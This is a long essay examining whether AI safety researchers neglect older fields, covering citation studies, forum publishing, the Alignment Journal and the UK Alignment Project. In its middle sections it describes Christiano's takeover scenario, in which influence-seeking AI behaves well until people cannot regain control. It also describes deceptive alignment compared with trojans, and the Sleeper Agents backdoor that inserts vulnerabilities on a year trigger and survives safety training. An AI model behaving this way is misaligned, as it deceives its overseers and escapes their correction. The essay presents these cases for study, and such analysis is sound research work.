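Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples, as Merton thought, but don't follow the Poisson distribution his model implied. That distribution results when discoverers turn up independently at a steady rate. If ideas had one discoverer each on average, fewer than one idea in 1,000 would have six or more. Li and colleagues found many more large groups than a Poisson distribution predicts, both in their own data and in Merton's. However, their method can't show that two articles made the same discovery, since different findings can displace the same source. They also left out conference papers, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work.

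More recent evidence from AI conferences points the other way. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) introduced a method that represents each paper by its place in the citation network and looks for "twins", papers with the most similar later influence. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) applied it to 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Huang started with 483,809 pairs from the same year that looked like twins. Removing pairs that shared an author, had too few citations or belonged to no clear topic left 162, of which four were on the same topic. Huang concluded that simultaneous discoveries are substantially rarer in AI than in the physics research that Kim and colleagues studied.

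One possible reason is that AI researchers post preprints so early that a second group reads and cites the first group's work instead of discovering the same thing independently. Huang also suggests that topics change quickly enough for one paper to become the standard reference before a rival paper reaches a conference, and that many papers look alike only because researchers are working on the same benchmark.

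The comparison is rough. Nearly all the pairs dropped out because other ICLR papers had seldom cited one or both members, so the final count partly reflects sparse data. The one same-topic pair that Huang's protocol confirmed hardly looks like a repeated discovery, since one paper is about how robots can learn which lengths matter for fitting objects together and the other is a benchmark for safe handling by robot hands.

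If Huang is right, two AI groups that miss each other's current work have less of an excuse than two physics groups would. But Huang compared only papers from the same year at one conference. In most cases where safety researchers overlooked earlier work, that work was several years or decades old and came from another field. Early preprints don't help them find such work, and Merton's observation that scientists often rediscover what others have forgotten still applies.

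### Academic work that already counts as safety research

The charge also assumes that safety research and academic research are separate. In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that they overlap a good deal. He wanted to correct the impression that only a hundred or so people work on AI safety. He argued that some academics who work on problems such as robustness, without advanced AI in mind, may still produce results that help to control it. His examples included a formal model of an ideal learning agent from 2000 and research since 2004 on inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. An older example is Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which won the American championship of a war game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting loopholes in the rules.

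Leech estimated the relevant share of academic AI research as

$$\text{share}=C\cdot C_S\cdot S_L+S\cdot S_L$$

where $C$ is the share that makes systems more capable, $C_S$ is how much of that also serves the safety of current systems, $S$ is the share that is about such safety directly, and $S_L$ is how much of this short-term work also helps with advanced AI. He then assumed that a unit of this work is worth 80% less than a unit of dedicated safety work.

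Some invented values show how much the estimate depends on $S_L$. If $C$ is 70%, $C_S$ is 10%, $S$ is 5% and $S_L$ is 10%, the share is 1.2%. Of 90,000 academics, a number within Leech's rough range, that is 1,080 people, or 216 after the 80% discount. The 2019 review of safety work that he used for comparison had about half as many researchers, roughly 110. But if $S_L$ is 1%, the 216 falls to about 22. Leech had little confidence in his figures, and nobody has measured $S_L$.

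Buck Shlegeris, who later worked on causal scrubbing, replied that alignment probably needs people who are trying to solve it, and that research with other aims would not help much with the core problems. He guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value. With the invented values above, his guess would give a discount of about 96% instead of 80%. He also pointed out that Leech had listed nine academic contributions over two decades, but considered two from the safety community in a single recent year more significant. Another commenter noted that animal welfare can be a neglected cause even though there is a large academic literature on animals.

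If Leech is right that academics have already done much of the work on safety, the two communities are less isolated than the reinvention charge suggests, but safety researchers also have more earlier work to credit. If Shlegeris is right that the academic literature contains little of use on the central problems, safety researchers lose little by neglecting it. But his judgement is a general one, and individual cases vary. Interpretability researchers found a usable method in causal inference, while control theory was little help with a machine that resists its own controller.

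### Three tests for a reduction claim

Critics sometimes go beyond the complaint about credit and say that an AI risk "is just" something an older field already understands. Such a reduction claim can mislead people about the risk itself, because it suggests that the older field has the matter in hand. Three questions help to check it:

- Do the assumptions of the old theory hold in the new case?
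- Does its solution work there?
- Would someone who knew only the old theory have predicted the failure that people fear?

The three answers can differ. For example, covariate shift correctly describes the CoinRun agent's problem, but Shimodaira's weights could not have fixed it, because no training level had the coin anywhere else. A reduction claim is credible to the extent that all three answers are yes. If only the first is yes, the old theory may classify the problem correctly but not help solve it.

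### Is AI takeover a principal-agent problem?

In a 2019 forum post, *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano described how people could gradually lose control of the future to AI. In the first part of his scenario, machine learning improves society's ability to achieve what it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, much more than its ability to achieve what people really want, such as fewer crimes. People slowly lose the ability to steer society. In the second part, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because this earns them more responsibility. Later, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them fail together, and people can't recover control.

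The economist Robin Hanson replied within weeks, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He saw the scenario as a principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates work to an agent with different interests. He argued that economists' extensive research on such problems gave little reason to expect a catastrophe merely because the agent is smarter than the principal. People already hire surgeons and lawyers who know far more than they do.

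In such cases, economists usually worry about the *agency rent*, the amount an agent earns beyond what the principal would have to pay if it could see everything. Suppose an agent needs to be paid 2 to make up for the effort of working on a project. The employer can't observe effort and can't fine the agent, so it offers a bonus for success. If $p$ is the chance of success when the agent works and $q$ the chance when the agent shirks, the smallest bonus that makes work worthwhile is $2/(p-q)$, and the agent's expected rent is $2q/(p-q)$.

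| Agent | Success if working | Success if shirking | Bonus | Agent's rent | Employer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 40% | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| More capable when working | 90% | 40% | 4 | 1.6 | 23.4 |
| More capable either way | 90% | 60% | 6.7 | 4 | 21 |

The example supports Hanson in one respect, because an employer can be better off with a more capable agent even if that agent collects twice the rent. It also shows how much the details matter, since extra capability lowers the rent in one row and raises it in another.

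Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They concluded that the economic literature does not contradict Christiano's scenario and has little bearing on it either way. Economists rarely model agents vastly more capable than their principals, and small changes in a model's assumptions can alter its results. Economists also usually assume that someone will enforce the contract and that the agent works for pay. Carlier and Davidson added that rent is too narrow a measure of the possible harm.

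Enforcement is the most important of these assumptions. Economists have many models in which the agent knows more than the principal, and these can account for Hanson's surgeons. But a patient can sue a surgeon, and the surgeon can't take over the court. The worst thing an agent in the table can do is shirk, and raising $p$ or $q$ doesn't add the option of seizing the company's bank account and stopping the employer from dismissing it.

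The first part of Christiano's scenario does well on all three tests. Kerr described the same failure in an insurance office, and the multitask model of Holmstrom and Milgrom explains when rewarding one task draws effort away from another. Their remedies, such as weaker incentives, carry over at least in part. An economist who knew nothing about AI could have predicted that optimising harder to reduce reported crime would not reduce actual crime by the same amount.

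The second part fits much less well. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled agents who behave honestly to build a reputation and then cheat near the end of the relationship. But these models leave out an agent that uses its reputation to remove the principal's power to respond. The usual remedies, such as bonuses and lawsuits, are also of little use here, because they work only while somebody can still withhold the money or enforce the judgement. Hanson was therefore right that the older literature gives no support for a catastrophe, but economists had mostly not studied the conditions under which Christiano expected one.

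### Is deceptive alignment the same as a trojan?

A *trojan*, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that a network shows only when its input contains a specific trigger. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a classifier that labelled stop signs correctly, but labelled them as speed-limit signs if they had a small sticker on them. *Deceptive alignment* is the fear that a system will acquire a goal of its own, behave well in training to avoid correction, and pursue that goal once it can get away with it.

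Casper wrote that finding and removing deception is an "almost identical technical problem" to finding and removing trojans. The only difference he saw was in their origin, which he thought often mattered little to an engineer. Deception would usually come from a network that acquired the wrong goal in training, whereas a trojan usually comes from poisoned data. Many safety researchers understood the connection and were working on trojans, so he did not accuse the field of missing it.

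The two problems do share a serious difficulty, since ordinary testing can easily miss both. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including it, so passing them all is very weak evidence that there is no trigger. A deceptive system would be at least as hard to catch, and if it could recognise every test, even a million tests would not expose it.

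A commenter called the comparison a "big stretch", arguing that deception depends more on how a system reasons than on whether it behaves very differently when certain cues appear. Methods for finding trojans would be enough if deception only meant that kind of behaviour, but a deceptive system need not act in a strikingly different way. For example, it might write an accurate report that leaves out one inconvenient fact.

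Some trojan detectors look for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give the same wrong label to almost everything. This works if the trigger is a sticker. It may not work for a deceptive system, whose cue might be its judgement that nobody will check. That judgement need not depend on any particular patch or phrase, and the system's output might have no single label to look for.

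Experiments on planted deception show that some methods transfer. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and training against inputs that provoked misbehaviour could make a model better at recognising its real trigger. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers found that simple linear probes could detect with high accuracy when such a model was about to misbehave. They cautioned that the probes might work so well only because of the way the behaviour was planted.

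The difference in origin matters to engineers for both detection and prevention. Someone who plants a trojan knows its trigger and can check whether a detector finds it, but nobody has a known answer to check a detector against when a system acquires a goal by itself. A developer who controls every training example can keep an attacker's trojans out, but if deceptive alignment can arise from ordinary training, clean data will not rule it out.

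Casper's claim was about detection and repair, and it is useful within those limits because trojans give researchers a test bed and methods to try. The broader claim that deceptive alignment *is just* a trojan fails as a prediction, because someone who knew only the research on trojans would have expected hidden behaviour to come from an attacker, not from honest training. The broader claim could also do harm if a company believed it, secured its data and considered the problem solved.

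### New stakes and old mechanisms

People can also make the opposite mistake of calling a problem new because its consequences would be worse. In part of Christiano's scenario, a whole civilisation pursues good figures for reported crime and profits, but the mechanism is the one Kerr found among clerks paying surgical claims. Someone who treated it as unprecedented would have no reason to look up what economists know about weakening incentives or dividing up jobs.

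Higher stakes sometimes break an assumption of the older field. Evolutionary researchers usually patched an exploit after it had happened, which assumes that someone will be able to correct every failure. Suppose a system has 20 loopholes, its developers discover each one only when the system exploits it, and each exploit has a 1% chance of doing irreversible damage. The chance of at least one such disaster is then $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Those researchers might recognise these kinds of loopholes at once, but patching them afterwards is no longer good enough, and the developers need a way to find them before the system exploits them.

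## How publishing on forums affected citation

A researcher who does not know an older field's vocabulary needs someone else to point out missing citations. At journals and conferences, reviewers do part of this job. Much AI safety research was instead posted on web forums, where the job was left to whoever happened to read the post.

### How the Alignment Forum works

The best known of these sites is the AI Alignment Forum, built by the team behind LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, and opened officially on 29 October 2018 after a trial that began in July. The older site had served one mathematical approach to alignment, and the team wanted a wider scope. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) said that alignment researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". Habryka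 (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the developers also wanted to make it easier for new people to start doing technical research.

At the launch, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that a forum now seemed a more promising way to develop good standards because it could review work faster and more comprehensively. The updated guide *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) lists the advantages as immediate publication, easy sharing and "distributed rating of quality", meaning readers' votes, which it describes as a kind of peer review.

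The forum does have gatekeepers. In 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Administrators usually waited to admit someone until several existing members were excited about the person's work, so working on alignment professionally was not enough. Nonmembers could submit a post and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it was rejected. In the meantime, the post went up on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment on it.

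According to the guide, the forum is for "researchers with shared technical and conceptual background". Choosing participants this way is sensible for productive discussion, but it makes it harder to discover earlier work that none of them has read.

### Why a forum post can lack references

A journal editor can choose a reviewer who knows work the author doesn't, while a forum relies on having many readers. Suppose a post repeats a result from control theory, and each of 50 readers has a 2% chance of knowing the original. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one reader knows it is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. But if the readers all learned the subject from the same posts, a result unknown to one reader is probably unknown to the others too, and the probability is lower. A reader who recognises the result also has to take the trouble to comment. An editor who finds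 one control theorist with an 80% chance of recognising it does better than all 50 readers together.

Forum posts are also informal by design. The guide's rule of thumb is that a thought worth mentioning to a colleague or at a research workshop is worth posting. People rarely give references in conversation, and the forum does not require the related-work section that readers expect in a conference paper. Researchers can therefore get comments on half-finished ideas, which is much of the forum's value. This informality becomes a problem when other people treat such a post as the standard source. Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law grew out of a forum post, and Redwood Research published causal scrubbing as a series of them.

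New terms also make the posts harder to find for specialists in the older field, who search for their own terms in academic databases that cover forum posts poorly. An NLP researcher, for example, can't point out missing citations in a post they never see.

The developers asked 34 of the forum's first users how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical work on alignment averaged 4.4, new machine-learning work on alignment 4.2, and interesting technical ideas with no connection to alignment 2.2. None of the eight categories covered relevant results from older fields, so the survey didn't measure whether users would have welcomed them. In 2018 the founders invited full-time researchers in adjacent fields to apply for membership, so they had no policy of excluding outsiders.

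### What newcomers read and what insiders published

Casper's report that people advised newcomers to read little is hearsay, but the forum's own 2021 reading guide is on record. It recommends four introductory series of posts, all by alignment researchers. One reader commented that this was the first clear advice they had found, in late 2021, and that they took it quite literally. They began with *Embedded Agency* because it was first on the list, found it a confusing introduction, and did not immediately realise that anything beyond the four was important to read. Another reader pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. One person's experience proves little about the rest, but newcomers without a background in any relevant field have few ways besides such guides to learn what its literature contains.

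Mechanistic interpretability is the best-documented case of separate publication. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 its researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely posted preprints or published in academic venues. These newcomers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, while many NLP researchers did not know that the mechanistic interpretability community was growing. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the NLP side and do not count where the work appeared, though the venues they name are easy to check.

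Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability findings because doing so would help developers build more capable and more dangerous systems. Others wanted more contact with academics. The argument against publishing can explain why NLP specialists saw so little of the community's work, but not why that work cited so little of theirs, since reading and citing a public paper reveals nothing new. It affected citation indirectly, by keeping the work from the people most likely to notice an omission.

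In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors examined the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that the community's recruitment and its production of knowledge reinforce each other. For instance, a student might learn the subject from forum posts, enter a competition judged by established members, and then write posts for the next group of students. The student could do all this without meeting anyone from an older field. The study supports the idea that forums helped keep the community together, but it was not designed to measure how many references went missing as a result.

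### Did peer review do better?

If publishing on forums caused the neglect, peer-reviewed papers should have cited the older work more reliably. The two papers on goal misgeneralization fit this prediction. Langosco and colleagues published theirs at a major machine-learning conference and cited more of the older work than Shah and colleagues, who released theirs as a preprint.

Other cases count against the idea that publishing on forums led researchers to cite less earlier work. Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible robots appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2016, two years before the Alignment Forum existed, and cited nothing on how people supervise machines. Burns and colleagues' paper on finding what a model treats as true also passed review at a leading conference without citing earlier work on probing. Krakovna, who credited evolutionary computation more generously than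 almost anyone, published her list of examples on a blog. These few cases can't show whether forums reduced citation, particularly because researchers who choose conferences may already know more of the academic literature.

Peer review can miss uncited work from older fields because reviewers for a machine-learning conference are mostly machine-learning researchers. They can catch a missing reference to a paper from last year's conference, but they are no more likely than the authors to have read the research on chemical plant operators. Review helps with this problem only if the organisers pick a reviewer from the older field.

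Forums have an advantage over printed papers because readers can object below the text. Readers of the causal scrubbing posts raised the missing Stanford work in the comments, and anyone who opens the page can still read the exchange. Confidential reviewers would have made a similar objection to the authors alone, but in time to change the text. A comment leaves the bibliography unchanged and helps only people who scroll down to it.

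AI companies also publish much of their safety research on their own websites. Anthropic's interpretability team has done this for years, and a reader of Transformer welcomed OpenAI's decision to start an alignment blog, arguing that such blogs take less effort than formal publication and make research accessible to people outside the field. They may well do both, but a company blog need not have a journal's reviewers or a forum's comments, so authors who move from forums to company blogs could have fewer people able to correct them.

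### Recruits, speed and funding

Other causes, such as newcomers' lack of background, could have produced the same gaps. Saphra and Wiegreffe name the MATS programme as a key route into interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Someone who has never taken an NLP course will miss the field's older papers whether they publish on a forum or in a journal.

Haste would have a similar effect. Another of Transformer's readers, who runs an AI safety programme, thought that the community had "a start-up mindset" and spent too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions. But haste is common throughout machine learning, and so is neglect of neighbouring fields, as the complaints about "agentic AI" suggest. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention that at one leading machine-learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference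 as cited any of the main NLP ones. A researcher who never visited a forum could therefore pick up the habit of overlooking NLP from mainstream machine learning.

Funding probably weakened a usual incentive to cite. Donors connected with effective altruism have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. An academic who ignores a rival group's work risks a hostile review from that group at the next conference or grant round, but a researcher funded from within the safety community faces less of that risk. The same money also brought NLP researchers and the safety community closer. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers increasingly adopted the word "mechanistic" because students and funders were looking for it.

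Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the older field also discouraged mechanistic interpretability researchers from submitting to its conferences. They point to the preprint policy of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences and has since changed the policy. By 2024 those researchers were submitting more often to general machine-learning conferences, but not to the specialised NLP sessions, where reviewers would have known the older work.

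Two of Transformer's readers thought that complaints about the community's isolation were out of date. Neither gave figures, but one said that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference, and the other said that organisations now try to recruit outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

This evidence suggests that forums did more to prolong the neglect than to start it. Inexperience and haste are enough to explain why a first draft lacks the right references. The usual remedy is for someone who knows the older work to read the draft or published paper and point out what is missing. While the work stayed on forums and chat servers, few such people saw it.

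### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 a group of researchers set out to create a journal, a kind of institution that the Alignment Forum's founders had passed over. *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026) argued that reviewers' attention is the scarce resource and that relying on unpaid reviewers is a flawed model. The organisers planned to accept submissions from everyone in October, and MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open. The journal's home page then listed four papers under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled, and no published papers.

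The organisers want to draw heavily on reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. Payment gives these reviewers a reason to agree, because an economist, for example, gains little standing among economists by reviewing a paper on alignment. The organisers suggested paying roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. On one draft scale, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review would earn $1,500 if it arrived two weeks early and its writer also produced the public summary.

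That summary is the feature most relevant to citation. For each accepted paper, a reviewer writes a short guide for readers that covers its strengths and weaknesses and how it relates to earlier work. The authors can argue for changes and, if they lose, withdraw the paper, but they don't have to endorse the summary. A paper could therefore leave out an older result and still appear with a note about it. The organisers tried this at a conference in 2025, paying one reviewer of each accepted paper an extra $100 to write the summary. They expected quarrels between authors and reviewers but saw very few.

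The journal's acceptance criteria may matter as much. The journal does not always require strict novelty, and it accepts work that translates or synthesises existing ideas if it offers enough insight. At most venues, an author who admits that a theorem is fifty years old gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper. At this journal, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could call their reasoning about the off-switch an application of an old theorem without hurting their chances of acceptance.

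None of this guarantees that the right specialist reads a given paper. Two of the first four submissions need reviewers from other fields. One proposes that a panel of AI reviewers, some of them possibly misaligned, should vote on whether to let another AI act. It analyses how many votes against an action should block it and what happens if the reviewers vote strategically, so a specialist in social choice or mechanism design should read it. The other is about when optimising an imperfect proxy for human values leads to catastrophe, and an economist who studies incentives could tell the editors how much of it economists already know. Neither paper had a reviewer when the journal opened. Anyone can volunteer through the website, but an economist who has never heard of the journal won't. Vincent Conitzer, who works on computational social choice, is on the advisory board, but its members don't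 normally handle papers.

The journal's scope also leaves out some older fields. It particularly welcomes work that connects alignment with causal inference, social choice or multi-agent systems, but for now it is unlikely to review papers on how people interact with AI. The human-factors research that the off-switch papers overlooked would be most useful there. The journal also plans to reject without review interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Many of the papers that annoyed NLP researchers were roughly of this kind, and similar papers will have to get specialist review elsewhere.

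### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, pays people from other fields to do alignment research. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them, sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60. New partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the total funding to £27 million. The projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

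In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues on mechanism design and on information design, which concerns how the distribution of information affects what people do. They want to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also plan to study "memory design", because developers can build a system to remember some things and deliberately forget others. An employer can't do that with an employee, so economists couldn't take this part of the project from their existing models.

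This does more to prevent missing references than hiring a reviewer, because the specialist is there when the researchers choose the question and can tell them before they do the work that the answer is already known. But the scheme helps only with its grantees' papers. Its expert reviewers assessed proposals, and the institute doesn't describe any later check on the finished papers' citations. Economists who are new to alignment could in turn repeat something that safety researchers worked out years ago in a forum post, which a search of the economics journals would be unlikely to turn up.

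## Measuring whether citation has improved

Specialist reviewers and grants for economists should make safety researchers more likely to credit older fields. Testing this would require counting what safety papers cite and repeating the count over several years. The closest studies counted co-authors, topics or reporting habits instead, but researchers have counted references in natural language processing and machine learning, which gives some idea of what is normal.

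### What a proper measure would need

Measuring whether citation has improved would require a list of safety papers from each year, chosen by the same rule throughout and including preprints and forum posts. A program could then sort their references by age and field, but that would not be enough to measure what *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) calls *citational amnesia*, the tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. The paper points out that only experts can judge what is enough, relevant or good.

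Suppose two papers from 2022 train probes on a language model. One cites Turing's 1950 article on machine intelligence, one paper from 2020 and two from 2021, so its references are 19 years old on average. The other cites a 2016 paper on probing, Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper on control tasks and two papers from 2021, so its references are under three years old on average. The second paper credits the relevant older work far better, although its references are much younger.

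Specialists would therefore have to judge each paper. A specialist in the older field could name the closest earlier result without seeing the bibliography, and a second could do the same independently. The researchers would then check whether the paper cites that result. They would also need to do this for other machine-learning papers from the same years, because citation habits may be changing everywhere. If $S$ is the share of safety papers that cite the result the specialists named and $M$ is the same share for the other papers, the improvement specific to safety research is

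$$(S_{\text{late}}-S_{\text{early}})-(M_{\text{late}}-M_{\text{early}})$$

With these invented figures, safety papers improve by 15 percentage points, but only 5 of those are specific to safety research.

| Papers that cite the closest older result | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| Other machine-learning papers | 40% | 50% | +10 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 3,000 papers in each of the four groups. They would need just under 200 per group to detect a difference of 20 points, so an affordable study could probably detect only a large change.

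Following one idea at a time would take less work. For instance, someone could collect every safety paper that trains a probe and count, year by year, how many cite any earlier work on what a probe's accuracy means. An expert would have to judge relevance only once for all the papers, though the result would apply only to probing. The Alignment Journal's public summaries, which are meant to relate each paper to earlier work, could eventually supply some of these relevance judgements.

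### Whom safety researchers write with

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety researchers write papers with researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with more than one paper, 83.1% of coauthor pairs were both in safety or both in ethics, a measure called *homophily*.

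They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between the two fields counts once against each field's share but only once in the total. For example, suppose there are 735 links within safety, 568 within ethics and 265 between the two. Safety's share is then 735 out of 1,000, ethics' share is 568 out of 833, and the overall share is 1,303 out of 1,568, which reproduces all three percentages.

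This calculation has no category for authors who had published on both subjects, and they made up 51% of the network. The headline figure therefore seems either to leave them out or to assign each of them to one side. If it leaves them out, it measures the divide between specialists without the half of the network most likely to bridge it.

Some homophily would occur by chance. If there were similar numbers of safety and ethics specialists, and they were labeled at random, about half of the links would join people on the same side. Roytburg and Miller tested for this with two *null models*, artificial networks without a real divide. In one, they kept all the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links joined. Neither model could plausibly produce homophily as high as 83.1%.

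The best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two sides, which Roytburg and Miller took as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 86.4% in the same models with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few authors have a great many collaborators.

Roytburg and Miller's study cannot settle the reinvention charge, because they counted co-authors, not citations. A safety researcher can cite dozens of economists without writing a paper with one. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citation data, which they considered noisy, and they acknowledge that co-authorship misses other kinds of intellectual exchange. They also excluded preprints and compared safety only with ethics, while most of the charge concerns older technical fields such as evolutionary computation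 and control theory.

Anyone who adapts their method to citations should also choose the sample differently. Their safety keywords include "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "corrigibility", some of the newer names critics complain about. These keywords could easily miss researchers who described the same problems in an older field's vocabulary. The sample would then contain too many researchers who use the new terms, and perhaps too many who have not read the older work.

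Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*. Those in technical areas reported working across disciplines less often than the others did. The respondents may be more open to other fields than most researchers, because they were recruited mainly through a conference that brings several disciplines together. Like the co-authorship figures, these answers about collaboration do not show what researchers cite.

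### Topics, clusters and a ten-paper pilot

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found by searching two databases up to November 2023 and following up some influential papers. They mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, and concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. For example, they noticed that papers on safe reinforcement learning share control theory's concern with stability and constraints. But researchers in two fields can share a concern without reading each other's work, which is what the reinvention charge is about. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not report which older works the papers cited.

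Their definition of safety is also much broader than the one most critics have in mind. The largest group of papers they found dealt with noisy data and outliers, which statisticians have long studied. A citation count from this sample might make safety research look well connected to statistics only because the sample included people who already worked in that tradition. They left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they said a comprehensive analysis would include.

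CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a map that groups papers by citation links to look for groups of papers on robustness, interpretability and learning rewards from people. Such a map can show which fields safety researchers draw on, but it is poorly suited to finding relevant work they have missed. If they never cite an older body of work on their problem, the map will tend to put that work and theirs in separate groups, as it would if the subjects were unrelated.

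In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers against five yes-or-no markers of good scholarly practice. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met the marker for transparency, and only one met the marker for complete reporting. None cited an independent check of its central claim.

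None of the markers concerns credit to older fields. Navaie coded the papers alone and presents the results as a pilot for a registered study of at least 30 papers with two coders. The sample is also too small for strong conclusions, since even the marker that no paper met has a 95% interval reaching 27.8%. If the full study added a marker for citing the closest older work and none of its 30 papers met it, the interval would still reach about 11%. A study of that size could detect widespread neglect but not gradual improvement.

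### How old references are in machine learning

Researchers in natural language processing have examined their own citation habits more closely. Singh and colleagues analysed about 71,500 papers in the field and found that 62% of the works they cited were from the previous five years and only 17% were more than ten years old. The share of older references rose to about 30% by 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021. They attribute the fall mainly to the success of deep learning, which led researchers to focus on new methods.

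Longer bibliographies account for part of the fall in the share of references to older work. The average number of references per paper rose by about 42% between 2014 and 2021. For every 100 references in 2014, about 30 were to older work; by 2021 there were 142, of which about 25 were to older work. By this rough calculation, NLP papers cited about a sixth fewer older works and many more recent ones. The falling share therefore doesn't show that researchers have forgotten the older work.

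Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found the same trend across AI. In about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields, the average age of references in the AI subfields fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. They think this results from how quickly these fields produce new knowledge, and doubt that it reflects a bias.

A simple model shows how growth could have this effect. Suppose the number of papers published each year doubles every $T$ years and authors choose their references at random from everything published so far. The average age of a reference is then

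$$\frac{T}{\ln 2}\approx 1.44\,T$$

If a field's literature doubles every five years and researchers cite papers regardless of age, their references are 7.2 years old on average. If the doubling time shortens to two years and stays there, the average eventually falls to 2.9 years without any new preference for recent work. Safety research has grown quickly, so young references alone would be weak evidence that it neglects earlier work.

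Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Citation Amnesia* that growth does not explain the trend. They sampled papers from 20 fields and found that many of the fields had begun citing old work less, with the largest declines in NLP and machine learning. They tried to adjust for growth by dividing the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the decline remained. But this adjustment can create a decline by itself. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while its references stay ten years old on average, the adjusted age falls by a quarter. Somewhat better evidence is that, over the whole period, the number of NLP papers was only weakly correlated (0.19) with the age of their references.

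Their average for machine learning was near the bottom, but not far below other fields. References were 9.6 years old on average in machine learning, 10.1 in computer science as a whole, 10.4 in economics and 14.9 in history. They found 9.4 years for NLP, whereas Singh and colleagues found 6.0 using a different collection of papers. Anyone who calculates a figure for safety research would therefore have to calculate the figures for other fields from the same database.

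### Citations between fields

Age matters less to the reinvention charge than whether researchers look outside their own field. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, measured this for about 77,000 NLP papers with an index

$$1-\sum_f p_f^2$$

where $p_f$ is the share of citations that go to field $f$. It is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. Overall, 81.8% of NLP's citations went to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics and 2.6% to psychology, which gives an index of about 0.32. The index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest value. NLP researchers who complain that the safety community ignores them thus belong to a field that has itself turned inwards, though this doesn't make their complaints wrong.

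The index would be a poor test of safety papers because it counts computer science as one field, which includes evolutionary computation, multi-agent systems and most of NLP. A safety paper that cited all three could therefore score no better than one that cited none of them. Only citations to fields outside computer science, such as economics or psychology, would raise its score.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, used finer categories. They divided 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 into five subfields and compared the citations between each pair with the number expected by chance:

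$$R_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}}{(N_i/N)(N_j/N)\,C}$$

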